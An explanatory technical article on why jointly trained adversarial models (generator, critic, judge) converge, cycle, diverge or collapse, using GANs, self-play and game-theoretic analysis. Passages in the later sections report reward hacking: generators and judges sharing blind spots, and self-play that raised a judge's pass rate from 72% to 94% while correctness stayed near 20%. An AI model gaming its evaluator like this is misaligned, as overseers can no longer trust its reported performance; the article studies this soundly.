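# Convergence and cycling when adversarial AI models are trained together

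## What is trained together, and what it means to converge

Joint training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a developer updates two or more models during the same run, each on data or rewards that depend on the others' current behavior. In adversarial joint training, the models have opposed goals. One produces answers and another looks for faults in them, and any gain for one is a loss for the other. Developers apply it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly for tasks without an answer key, such as writing a biography, which can be wrong in hundreds of ways, or a program, which can fail on inputs that nobody thought to test.

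Training models against each other should push both sides to improve, but whether it does is hard to predict. In ordinary training, a model descends towards the minimum of a fixed loss function. Here, each model's loss function changes whenever the other models learn, so the run may cycle, diverge, or converge to a useless solution.

### Generator, critic and judge

The pipeline in *RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, has all the roles in a simple form. One language model, the generator, writes an eight-sentence biography of a given person. A second, the critic, names one claim in it that is probably wrong. A fixed procedure then checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the claim is wrong, the generator receives 1 if it is right, and the other model receives 0. The procedure, which the paper calls a "validator", acts as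 the judge, the model or procedure whose verdict sets the rewards of the others. It is also an outside check, since neither trained model can alter it.

For each person, the generator writes ten biographies, and the critic proposes four suspect facts per biography. Both models then learn from the verdicts by direct preference optimisation, which makes winning outputs more likely and losing ones less likely while keeping the model close to a reference policy. A policy is a model viewed as a rule for choosing outputs, and the reference policy is a copy of the model.

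The reason for setting this up as a contest is that a biography counts as correct only if every claim in it holds, which is the same as saying that its worst claim holds. Checking all the claims is expensive. So the critic searches for the worst one, and the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi^g}\;\min_{\pi^c}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)],$$

where the generator $\pi^g$ answers prompt $s$ with text $a$, the critic $\pi^c$ picks a requirement $c$, and $R$ is 1 if the text meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. With a generator of eight billion parameters, 88.9% of the claims were correct at the end of training, after about 77,000 checks. A rival method that verified every claim reached 86.7% after about 439,000.

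*RLAC* also tested a frozen critic, using a smaller generator. The share of correct claims was slightly higher than with a trained critic, 82.5% against 81.7%. But the generator had learned to claim less, and the number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 in the untrained model to 17.8. With the trained critic, it rose to 21.6.

### Three older techniques

Much of what researchers know about unstable joint training comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to produce data such as images and a discriminator to tell that data from real samples. In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) write the objective as a single function that the discriminator is trained to raise and the generator is trained to lower.

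In reinforcement learning from a learned reward, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons between pairs of answers. They then train the generator to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The reward model is a critic, but it usually stays frozen, so the training is joint only if developers retrain the reward model on the generator's new outputs.

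Self-play trains a model against copies of itself, as in programs for chess and Go. For language models, the game is often a contest of preferences. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a preference model gives the probability that one answer beats the other. *RSPO* (2025) describes the usual training loop, in which the opponent in each round is the latest version of the model and the run returns the final version.

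### Which models learn and which stay fixed

Current pipelines for language models differ mainly in how many of the roles the developer updates.

- The generator and the critic learn while the judge stays frozen, as in *RLAC*. In *EvoLM* (2026) the critic writes grading criteria for each question, and a judge with fixed parameters scores answers against them. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates the two updates for three rounds, with an off-the-shelf model computing the critic's reward.
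- The generator learns together with its reward model. *Cooper* (2025) keeps this pair tied to the facts by using a fixed rule to pick out a correct answer, which then serves as the reward model's positive example.
- The critic learns to tell generated text from genuine text, as in a GAN. *TraceForge* (2026) does this with written-out reasoning, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) with, among other things, grant texts.
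- One model plays both sides. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) the same network writes attacks meant to elicit harmful replies and defends against them, under the verdict of a separate verifier.
- Everything learns, the judge included. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, update an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, and the judge learns from labels that a panel of outside models settles by majority vote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, have one network pose questions, answer them and grade both, and they update all three roles at once. The only reward for the grading role is for producing a score in a readable format.

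Of these differences, the source of the judge's standards matters a good deal. In Tan and colleagues' setup the standards come from models outside the loop, while in Chen and colleagues' they come from a formatting rule.

### Games, equilibria and the duality gap

Game theory has terms for describing where such a run can end. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The rewards in *RLAC*'s biography game always add up to 1, which is equivalent, since subtracting a half from each makes them sum to zero without changing either player's incentives. A general-sum game has no such restriction. Chen and colleagues' pipeline is general-sum. When the judge's score for an answer rises by one point, the answering role gains half a point and the questioning role loses a third of a point. The two roles therefore compete over difficulty, but both gain from tidy formatting.

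A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy may be random, so playing rock, paper or scissors with probability one third each counts as a single strategy.

A leader-follower equilibrium (also called a Stackelberg equilibrium) is a solution in which one player commits first and the other responds optimally. *RLAC*'s objective has this order built in, since the critic chooses its complaint after seeing the biography. Order can matter a great deal, because a player who must announce rock, paper or scissors in advance always loses. If both players may randomise, order stops mattering in simple zero-sum games like this one, because the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities and the best guaranteed result is the same whoever commits first. The payoff is not linear in the weights of neural networks.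 Sidheekh and colleagues note that for GANs one can typically expect only a local Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by a small change.

The duality gap measures the distance from equilibrium. Let the first player choose $x$ to raise a payoff $u$, and the second choose $y$ to lower it. Then

$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y)=\max_{x'}u(x',y)\;-\;\min_{y'}u(x,y').$$

Adding and subtracting $u(x,y)$ shows that the gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best response. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $(x,y)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

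Computing the duality gap for neural networks is intractable because finding each best response is a hard optimisation problem. Researchers therefore estimate it by copying each model, training the copy for a while against its frozen opponent, and measuring how much it improves. Sidheekh and colleagues found that the copies do not move at a point where the gradients vanish, so the estimate is near zero even if a larger change of strategy would improve a model's performance. To address this, they add a little random noise to the copies before training them. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) objects that both versions assume GANs converge to Nash equilibria, which they may not do on high-dimensional data.

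### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If both players open with rock and then always play the move that beats the other's previous move, they both play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and so on forever.

| Round | Both play | Score | Gap of the current moves | Gap of the averages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | paper | 0 | 2 | 1 |
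| 3 | scissors | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | rock | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | rock | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |

The current moves never improve. Every move can be beaten, so each side could gain 1 by switching and the gap stays at 2. Over a full rotation, however, each player uses every move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. In later rounds, the gap for the players' average play is at most 2 divided by the number of rounds. If the players instead open with rock against paper, the rotation takes six rounds and each player alternately loses and wins, but each still uses every move a third of the time over a full rotation.

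*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for any zero-sum game of this type: the gap of the averages equals the players' total regret divided by the number of rounds. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned. At round 100, each player has a total score of 0 but would have earned 1 by always playing paper, so the total regret is 2 and the gap is 2/100, as in the table. The averages therefore converge under any learning method whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, though the actual play may still cycle or become chaotic.

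Responding to the last move is not such a method. Its average matches the equilibrium here because of the game's symmetry. If a win with rock counts double, the rotation still averages to a third each, but the equilibrium becomes a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors.

### Why the last model matters

The last iterate is the set of models at the end of training. The average iterate is the mixture of all strategies played during training, each weighted by how often it was played. The difference between the two is a serious obstacle for neural networks but a small one in rock-paper-scissors, where a player can keep a tally of past strategies and play the average.

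Averaging the weights of saved versions of a network (checkpoints) does not average their outputs. For example, if a toy network outputs the square of its single weight, checkpoints with weights 1 and −1 both output 1, but the network with their average weight, 0, outputs 0. Real networks are far more complicated, and *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) gives the impossibility of averaging in such nonconvex problems as a reason to want guarantees about the iterates themselves.

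Reproducing the average faithfully requires keeping the checkpoints and drawing one at random for each conversation. Wang and colleagues consider storing and running them prohibitively expensive for language models. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) points out that poor strategies from early in the run also stay in the mixture. A user assigned the rock checkpoint still gets a model that always plays rock.

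A single network can play the equilibrium. A language model samples its outputs, so it can choose each of three replies a third of the time. The difficulty is getting training to settle there, and theory often doesn't cover the model that practitioners evaluate. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves convergence for the average iterate and lists as a limitation that practitioners evaluate the last one.

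### Four ways for a run to end

A run converges if the last iterate approaches an equilibrium. It cycles if it keeps returning to earlier strategies without getting closer to one. It diverges if the models move further from equilibrium, typically in widening swings. It collapses if it settles on a degenerate solution that earns reward without doing the task.

A flat reward curve is compatible with more than one of these. In the table above, the score is zero in every round, which is also the average score at equilibrium, yet the players keep cycling through their strategies. *TraceForge* stopped after five rounds because the judge's mean score for authenticity had stopped improving, with generated reasoning at 0.68 and genuine reasoning at 0.66. The generator still had room to improve, even though these scores resemble the balance a GAN aims for. Picking the best of four generated candidates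 raised the score to 0.82, so the generator could already produce text that the judge rated much higher.

Curves that move are also hard to interpret. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018), which proposed the duality gap as a way to monitor training, shows an image GAN whose losses oscillate so much that it is hard to tell when the model stops improving. In the grant-writing experiment of *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, the rate at which generated text fooled the critic repeatedly dropped and recovered. The curve alone doesn't show whether this was cycling or a critic catching up with a generator that was really improving. Even a higher curve may belong to the worse model. In *RLAC*, the share of challenged facts that turned out to be correct rose quickly to about 0.81 against a frozen critic and had reached only about 0.6 by round 16 against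 a trained critic, but the generator trained against the latter gave more correct facts.

Even if training converges, the result can be bad, because an equilibrium is only a state in which no player can gain by changing its behaviour alone. For example, if the three roles in Chen and colleagues' method are treated as separate players, the judge could give everything full marks, in the right format. The answering role would then earn the maximum reward whatever it wrote, the questioning role could not make a question count as difficult, and the judge would already have its full format reward. No player could gain by acting differently on its own, so the duality gap, extended to three players by adding up what each could gain, would be zero, even though the answers might be worthless. Nothing in the judge's own reward rules out this outcome, but the actual runs did not end there. Chen and colleagues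 report an average gain of 4.54% across benchmarks for a model with three billion parameters.

Less extreme versions do occur. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes generators and evaluators that adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play on school mathematics problems raised the share of answers the judge passed from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

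## Why simultaneous gradient updates circle or spiral outward

In rock-paper-scissors, the players kept circling because each jumped straight to the best reply to the last move. Neural networks change more gradually. A training step computes the gradient of a model's loss, which is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. These small steps don't stop the circling, and a game with two numbers is enough to show why.

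### The game xy

One player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, because if either number differs from zero, the opponent can gain without limit by moving far enough. The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so if both players adjust continuously,

$$\dot x=-y,\qquad \dot y=x.$$

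Their squared distance from equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, changes at the rate $2x(-y)+2y(x)=0$. The players therefore move around a circle forever, at whatever distance they started.

Computers take steps of a finite size $h$. With simultaneous updates, both players compute their steps from the same old values:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-h\,y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+h\,x_k.$$

Squaring and adding cancels the cross terms and leaves

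$$x_{k+1}^2+y_{k+1}^2=(1+h^2)\,(x_k^2+y_k^2).$$

The distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ at every step because each step follows the tangent of the circle and so ends slightly outside it. With $h=0.1$ and a start at $(1,0)$, the first lap takes 63 steps and ends 37% further out.

| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
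| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.64 |

A smaller step slows the spiral without reversing it. With steps of 0.01, the players need 1,000 updates to make the same number of turns around the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by about 5%. Developers often shrink the step size during a run, which can stop the growth. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the distance levels off at about 1.92 times its starting value, but the players keep circling at that distance, ever more slowly, and never converge.

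Averaging doesn't always help either. Adding up the updates for $x$ shows that the average of $y$ over the first $T$ steps is $(x_0-x_T)/(hT)$. This average tends to zero if $x_T$ stays bounded, as it does in continuous time. With a fixed step size, the swings in $x_T$ grow exponentially, so the swings in the average eventually grow too.

### Pull, rotation and the eigenvalue test

The same analysis works for any game with smooth losses, at least close to a point where all the gradients vanish. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, put the players' gradients into one long vector $\xi$, so that training follows $-\xi$. They then take the matrix $H$ of derivatives of $\xi$, which records how each player's gradient changes when any player's weights move. With a single loss function this matrix is always symmetric, but in a game it need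 not be. It splits in exactly one way into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$H=S+A,\qquad S=\tfrac12(H+H^{\mathsf T}),\qquad A=\tfrac12(H-H^{\mathsf T}).$$

If $w$ is the players' joint displacement from the fixed point, then $\xi\approx Hw$, and half the squared distance changes at the rate $-w^{\mathsf T}Hw$. For an antisymmetric matrix, $w^{\mathsf T}Aw$ is always zero, so this rate equals $-w^{\mathsf T}Sw$. Only the symmetric part can pull the players in or push them out, while the antisymmetric part turns them. In the game $xy$,

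$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has no symmetric part at all, and the players simply rotate.

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game with $A=0$ everywhere a potential game, in which simultaneous training is gradient descent on a single function. They call a game with $S=0$ everywhere a Hamiltonian game, after the equations for frictionless motion in physics, and prove that continuous training then conserves $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$. For $xy$, this is half the squared distance from the origin.

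Zero-sum games and Hamiltonian games are different classes, and neither contains the other. If one player minimises $x^2+y^2$ over $x$ and the other maximises it over $y$, the game is zero-sum but not Hamiltonian, and $x$ goes to zero while $y$ goes to infinity, without any rotation. The game with losses $x(y-b)$ and $-(x-a)y$ is Hamiltonian, so the players circle the point $(a,b)$ even though their losses don't sum to zero. A general-sum pipeline, such as Chen and colleagues' arrangement of one network in three roles, could therefore rotate as well.

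The usual test for convergence, as stated in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018), uses the eigenvalues of $J=-H$, the Jacobian of the update direction, at the fixed point. Each eigenvalue has the form $a+bi$, where $a$ is the rate of growth or decay along some direction and $b$ is the speed of rotation. If every $a$ is negative, continuous training that starts close enough to the fixed point converges to it exponentially. If any $a$ is positive, training that starts nearby does not converge to it in general. If every $a$ is zero, as in $xy$, the test is inconclusive.

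Finite steps make the condition stricter. A simultaneous step of size $h$ multiplies the corresponding component by $1+h(a+bi)$, and this number must have an absolute value below 1. For a negative $a$, that means

$$h<\frac{2|a|}{a^2+b^2}.$$

Suppose we add a small penalty to the game $xy$ for each player's distance from zero, making the payoff $0.05x^2+xy-0.05y^2$. The eigenvalues are then $-0.1\pm i$, and training converges only with step sizes below about 0.2. Without the $xy$ term, the step size limit would be 20. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, one of the main difficulties of gradient descent in games is that, even where it converges, rotation can force the step size so low that training becomes impractically slow.

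Their own definition of stability is different, since it looks at $S$ alone and calls a fixed point stable if $S$ has no negative eigenvalue nearby. They prove that such a point is a local Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium of $xy$ qualifies, although the players never reach it. It is also possible to pass the eigenvalue test at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Take

$$f(x,y)=-\tfrac12x^2+3xy-\tfrac32y^2,$$

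with $x$ minimising and $y$ maximising. At the origin, the first player would gain by moving $x$ in either direction if $y$ stayed at zero. But $y$ doesn't stay at zero. As soon as $x$ rises, the second player raises $y$ too, and the term $3xy$ pushes $x$ back down. The eigenvalues are $-1\pm i\sqrt5$, so training spirals inwards. The origin is a leader-follower equilibrium with the first player leading: the second player's best response is $y=x$, which turns the payoff into $x^2$, and the leader then does best at zero.

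Balduzzi and colleagues use the split to correct the rotation with symplectic gradient adjustment, which adds a multiple of $A^{\mathsf T}\xi$ to the gradient. In the game $xy$, $A^{\mathsf T}\xi$ is $(x,y)$, so stepping against it moves the players straight towards equilibrium. In a small GAN experiment, plain simultaneous training failed completely, while the adjusted version converged quickly. In more general games, an adjustment with the wrong sign can attract training to an unstable point.

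### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder and colleagues found the same circling in about the simplest GAN possible, which they call the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator, which plays the part of the critic, gives any number $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a high score marks it as generated. The generator lowers and the discriminator raises

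$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0),\qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

At the only equilibrium, $\theta=\psi=0$, the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator cannot tell them apart. Continuous training follows

$$\dot\theta=-\psi f'(\psi\theta),\qquad \dot\psi=\theta f'(\psi\theta).$$

This is the game $xy$ played at a varying speed, so $\theta^2+\psi^2$ is again constant. The eigenvalues at equilibrium are $\pm f'(0)i$, or $\pm i/2$ for the usual $f$. Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous steps of any size move the pair further from equilibrium unless it starts there. Near equilibrium, with a step size of 0.1, the distance doubles in about 555 updates.

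Suppose the generator starts to the right of the data. The discriminator learns to score large numbers as fake, and its slope pushes the generator left. The slope keeps getting steeper while the generator is on the right, so it is steepest when the generator reaches the data, and the generator overshoots. The discriminator's slope then slowly reverses, and the same thing happens on the other side. Even a generator that starts exactly on the data will move away if the discriminator's slope isn't zero. Alternating the two models' updates, instead of making them simultaneously, stops the outward spiral here but not the circling.

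*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) trains the discriminator on the difference between its scores for real and generated samples. When the generator and discriminator have one parameter each, this loss gives the same gradients as the Dirac-GAN, so it also needs added regularisation to converge.

### When a GAN does settle

A year before the Dirac-GAN, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) proved a more encouraging theorem in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*. If both networks start close enough to a suitable equilibrium, simultaneous gradient training converges to it exponentially fast. The proof is for continuous time, and standard results extend it to small, shrinking steps. The theorem requires four conditions.

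- At the equilibrium, the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator gives every real sample a score of zero. An alternative version allows an imperfect generator if the discriminator is linear in its weights.
- The loss function $f$ curves downwards at zero, so $f''(0)<0$, and its slope there is not zero.
- Two functions must, in every direction, either curve upwards or be completely flat. One is the discriminator's mean squared score on real data, as a function of its weights. The other is the squared size of the equilibrium discriminator's gradient, as a function of the generator's weights.
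- Every generator near the equilibrium can produce exactly the same set of values as the data, though perhaps with different frequencies.

The Jacobian at the equilibrium shows where the stability comes from:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2f''(0)K_{DD}&f'(0)K_{DG}\\-f'(0)K_{DG}^{\mathsf T}&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $K_{DD}$ measures how strongly the discriminator's scores on real data respond to its weights, and $K_{DG}$ measures how the generator's weights affect the discriminator's gradient. The off-diagonal blocks make the two networks' weights rotate around the equilibrium. The generator's own block is zero because, when the discriminator scores everything zero, changing the generator's weights doesn't change its loss, so only the discriminator's block pulls the weights toward the equilibrium.

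In the Dirac-GAN, the score at the single data point is zero for any slope, so $K_{DD}=0$ and only rotation remains. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a generator at $\theta=0.01$ produces a value that never occurs in the data, which violates the fourth condition.

An example with spread-out data shows how the two results fit together. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the generator learns to match it by shifting a distribution of the same shape. All four conditions now hold, and $K_{DD}=\sigma^2$. For $\sigma$ below $\sqrt2$, the eigenvalues have real part $-\sigma^2/4$, and simultaneous steps converge locally if $h$ is below $2\sigma^2$. This limit is a generous 2 when $\sigma=1$, but only 0.02 when $\sigma=0.1$. In the second case, even in continuous time, the pair needs about 22 laps around the equilibrium to halve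 its distance from it.

Mescheder and colleagues argue that natural images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible pixel values, so training does little to flatten the discriminator's slope in directions that lead out of the slice. Penalties on the discriminator's gradient can flatten that slope and draw the updates toward equilibrium.

The choice of loss also affects whether training converges. The Wasserstein GAN uses $f(t)=t$, which has no curvature, so the discriminator's block vanishes even for well-spread data. Nagarajan and Kolter plot a two-parameter example in which the original GAN converges and the Wasserstein GAN orbits the equilibrium. They stress that their theorem is only local. It doesn't establish that a suitable equilibrium exists for a given pair of networks, or that training from a random start will get near one.

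### Rotation in larger networks

Two-parameter examples might not reflect how networks with millions of weights behave. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) tested for rotation in GANs trained with two common losses on a mixture of two bell curves, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The researchers drew a straight line from the initial weights to the best weights found in training, and measured the angle between this line and the joint gradient at points along it. The cosine of this angle switches sign abruptly at the end point under pure attraction, whereas under pure rotation it stays near zero and then shows a bump close to the end point.

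In every setting, the experiments showed the bump that indicates rotation, usually together with the sign switch that indicates the networks were also being pulled in. Many of the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian also had large imaginary parts, which is another sign of rotation. These results are good evidence that the rotation in the toy examples also occurs in real networks.

Their other result complicates the idea that training should find a Nash equilibrium. Most of the end points passed the eigenvalue test, but the generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss rather than a minimum. Some changes to its weights would have lowered its loss if the discriminator had been held fixed, as in the quadratic example above. The image GANs still scored well on a standard measure of image quality. A duality gap computed at such a point would be positive, even though training was stable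 and the generator was good.

*Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) makes a similar measurement on a more recent GAN. It compresses the training record to a few dimensions, estimates the eigenvalues of the joint dynamics there, and uses the amount of high-frequency oscillation to separate marginally stable runs from unstable ones. The estimate can miss directions that the compression discards. Berard and colleagues' networks are also far smaller than current language models, and they learned from a discriminator instead of a judge's verdicts, so it is still unclear how strong rotation is in a pipeline like *RLAC*.

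### Probabilities over strategies

The players so far have adjusted numbers without limits, but much of game theory deals with players who adjust the probabilities of a finite list of strategies. A standard method is to keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned, and to play the mixture that maximises the expected total minus a regulariser, which penalises concentrating probability on a few strategies. If the regulariser is the negative entropy of the mixture, the method becomes multiplicative weights, in which a player multiplies each strategy's probability by $e^{\varepsilon\times\text{payoff}}$ after every round and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A language model also turns scores into probabilities with an exponential formula, but training changes all its scores at once through shared weights, so the theorems below don't directly apply to it.

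Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study these methods in continuous time in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*. Their main theorem shows that, from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The theorem assumes a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use every strategy with positive probability. Each player's regulariser must be continuous, strictly convex and smooth away from the edges of the strategy space, but the two players may use different ones.

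The proof tracks the differences between the running totals. Each player's totals grow at rates that depend only on the opponent's mixture, so the flow of these differences preserves volume, like an incompressible fluid. A conserved quantity keeps the flow within a bounded region. For multiplicative weights, this quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current probabilities are from equilibrium, summed over the players. Henri Poincaré's 1890 theorem then implies that almost every path keeps returning close to its starting point.

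For games with no equilibrium that uses every strategy, Mertikopoulos and colleagues assume a strongly convex regulariser and prove that players gradually drop the strategies that no equilibrium uses, then keep moving among the rest. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses just one strategy in it. The regulariser doesn't prevent this because it stays bounded while the running payoff totals keep growing. A penalty included in every round's payoff has a different effect.

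Discrete rounds turn the cycles into outward spirals, as in the game $xy$. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Let $a$ and $b$ be the logarithms of the two players' odds of showing heads, so that both are zero at equilibrium. Multiplicative weights gives

$$a_{k+1}=a_k+2\varepsilon\tanh(b_k/2),\qquad b_{k+1}=b_k-2\varepsilon\tanh(a_k/2).$$

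Close to zero, $2\tanh(b/2)$ is almost exactly $b$, so the update is almost the same as for $xy$ with $h=\varepsilon$. Farther from zero, the drift slows but doesn't stop.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove this for zero-sum games in general. If some equilibrium uses every strategy, the divergence from it never falls, and play moves towards the boundary, where some probabilities are zero. They extend the result to players with different or slowly decreasing step sizes, and to networks where each linked pair of players plays a zero-sum game.

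Cheung (2018) independently proved a similar theorem in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*. He assumes constant steps of at most 1/4, payoffs between −1 and 1, an equilibrium that uses every strategy, and a start that gives every strategy some probability but is not itself an equilibrium. Under these assumptions, for any positive threshold, there is a round after which at least one strategy's probability is always below it. This happens because each discrete step slightly increases the quantity that continuous play conserves, and these increases add up without limit.

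The strategies that nearly vanish can recover. Cheung proves that if a two-player game has a unique equilibrium that uses every strategy, then for small enough steps at least two probabilities repeatedly fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover. This could be a bigger problem for a model that learns from its own samples. A reply with a probability of one in a billion will almost never come up, so training has little chance to reward it when it becomes useful again. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that play also diverges from equilibrium when the players update on sampled strategies with fixed step sizes.

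Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that in games with two strategies per player, gradient descent with a fixed step size has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The players' average strategies over all rounds therefore converge to equilibrium, even as their current strategies move away from it. Cheung cites a weaker general guarantee for multiplicative weights with constant steps, under which regret per round falls to roughly $\varepsilon$ but may not fall further.

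## What a third learner changes, and what no update rule can guarantee

In rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, the players' average strategies can approach equilibrium because one player's gain is the other's loss. That condition usually fails when a judge learns alongside the generator and the critic, because the judge has its own objective, such as matching outside labels in Tan and colleagues' setup.

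Three-player games include all the difficulties of two-player general-sum games, even when the three payoffs must add up to zero. This is because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if a third player with no moves receives whatever amount balances the total.

If every player's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the history of play still approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint strategies from which no player would gain by committing to one fixed strategy in advance. This condition is much weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2021), in *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, point out that such a distribution can consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

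### A toy system with three learners

The toy system below is an illustration invented here, not a published model. Let $g$, $c$ and $j$ be the distances, positive or negative, of the generator, critic and judge from the equilibrium at which the judge is right. They change as follows:

$$\dot g=-c,\qquad \dot c=g-bj,\qquad \dot j=bc-kj.$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the coupling between critic and judge, and $k$ is the strength of the judge's pull towards ground truth, for instance from labelled data. Each model follows the gradient of its own loss, which is $gc$ for the generator, $-gc+bcj$ for the critic and $-bcj+\tfrac12kj^2$ for the judge. The three losses add up to $\tfrac12kj^2$, so the game is zero-sum only when $k=0$.

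When $k=0$, the system rotates, but not necessarily around the right point, because $bg+j$ never changes. If $b=1$ and only the judge starts out wrong, at $j=1$, the models circle around $g=j=\tfrac12$, $c=0$, and their averages converge to that point. This point is a Nash equilibrium, as is every point with $c=0$ and $g=bj$. At all of them, the generator has adapted to the judge's error and no model can do better by changing alone.

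With $k$ above 0 and $b$ not 0, the whole system converges to the correct equilibrium. Half the squared distance from it changes at the rate $-kj^2$, so the pull acts only while the judge is wrong. But the judge can't stay right while the others are moving, because the critic keeps pushing it away from the truth. The pull thus drains motion from all three models, although it acts on only one. The eigenvalues are the roots of

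$$s^3+ks^2+(1+b^2)s+k,$$

and the standard test for a cubic gives them all negative real parts exactly when $k>0$ and $k(1+b^2)>k$. If $b=0$, the second condition fails. The judge then settles on the truth, but the generator and the critic keep circling.

A stronger pull doesn't always speed up convergence. The table shows the slowest decay rate for $b=1$.

| Pull towards truth, $k$ | Slowest decay rate | Time to halve the distance |
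|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 14 |

At $k=10$ the judge hardly responds to the critic, so it absorbs little of the other models' motion.

The system's behaviour depends heavily on the judge's objective, as two small changes show. If the judge's training pulls it towards a wrong value $m$ instead of 0, the eigenvalues stay the same, so the system converges just as fast, but the judge ends at $m$ and the generator at $bm$. If instead the critic and the judge both gain from the product $cj$, so that $\dot c=g+bj$, the coefficient $1+b^2$ becomes $1-b^2$. The system then diverges for every positive $k$ and nonzero $b$, even though the judge's training still pulls it towards the truth as strongly as before.

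The toy leaves out most of what makes real training difficult. Each model is a single number, the equations are linear, the gradients are exact, and the ground truth is always available. The models also influence each other only in pairs, whereas a real verdict depends jointly on the answer, the criticism and the judge. Even with these simplifications, simultaneous steps with $b=k=1$ converge only if the step size is below about 0.245.

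### Guarantees for more than two players

Some of the positive results depend on pairwise structure, as in a polymatrix game, where each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games. Cai and colleagues give a procedure for both polymatrix and two-player games that converts one learning method into another whose last iterates are the first method's averages. The new method therefore reaches an equilibrium only if those averages do. Their stated convergence rates are for two-player zero-sum games.

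*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) claims linear convergence for a different class of games, with any number of players, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. In a harmonic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, the players' possible gains and losses from switching strategies, suitably weighted, sum to zero at every combination of strategies. Giving the judge a reward for accuracy that doesn't depend on what the others do would generally upset this balance.

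### Games with no suitable equilibrium

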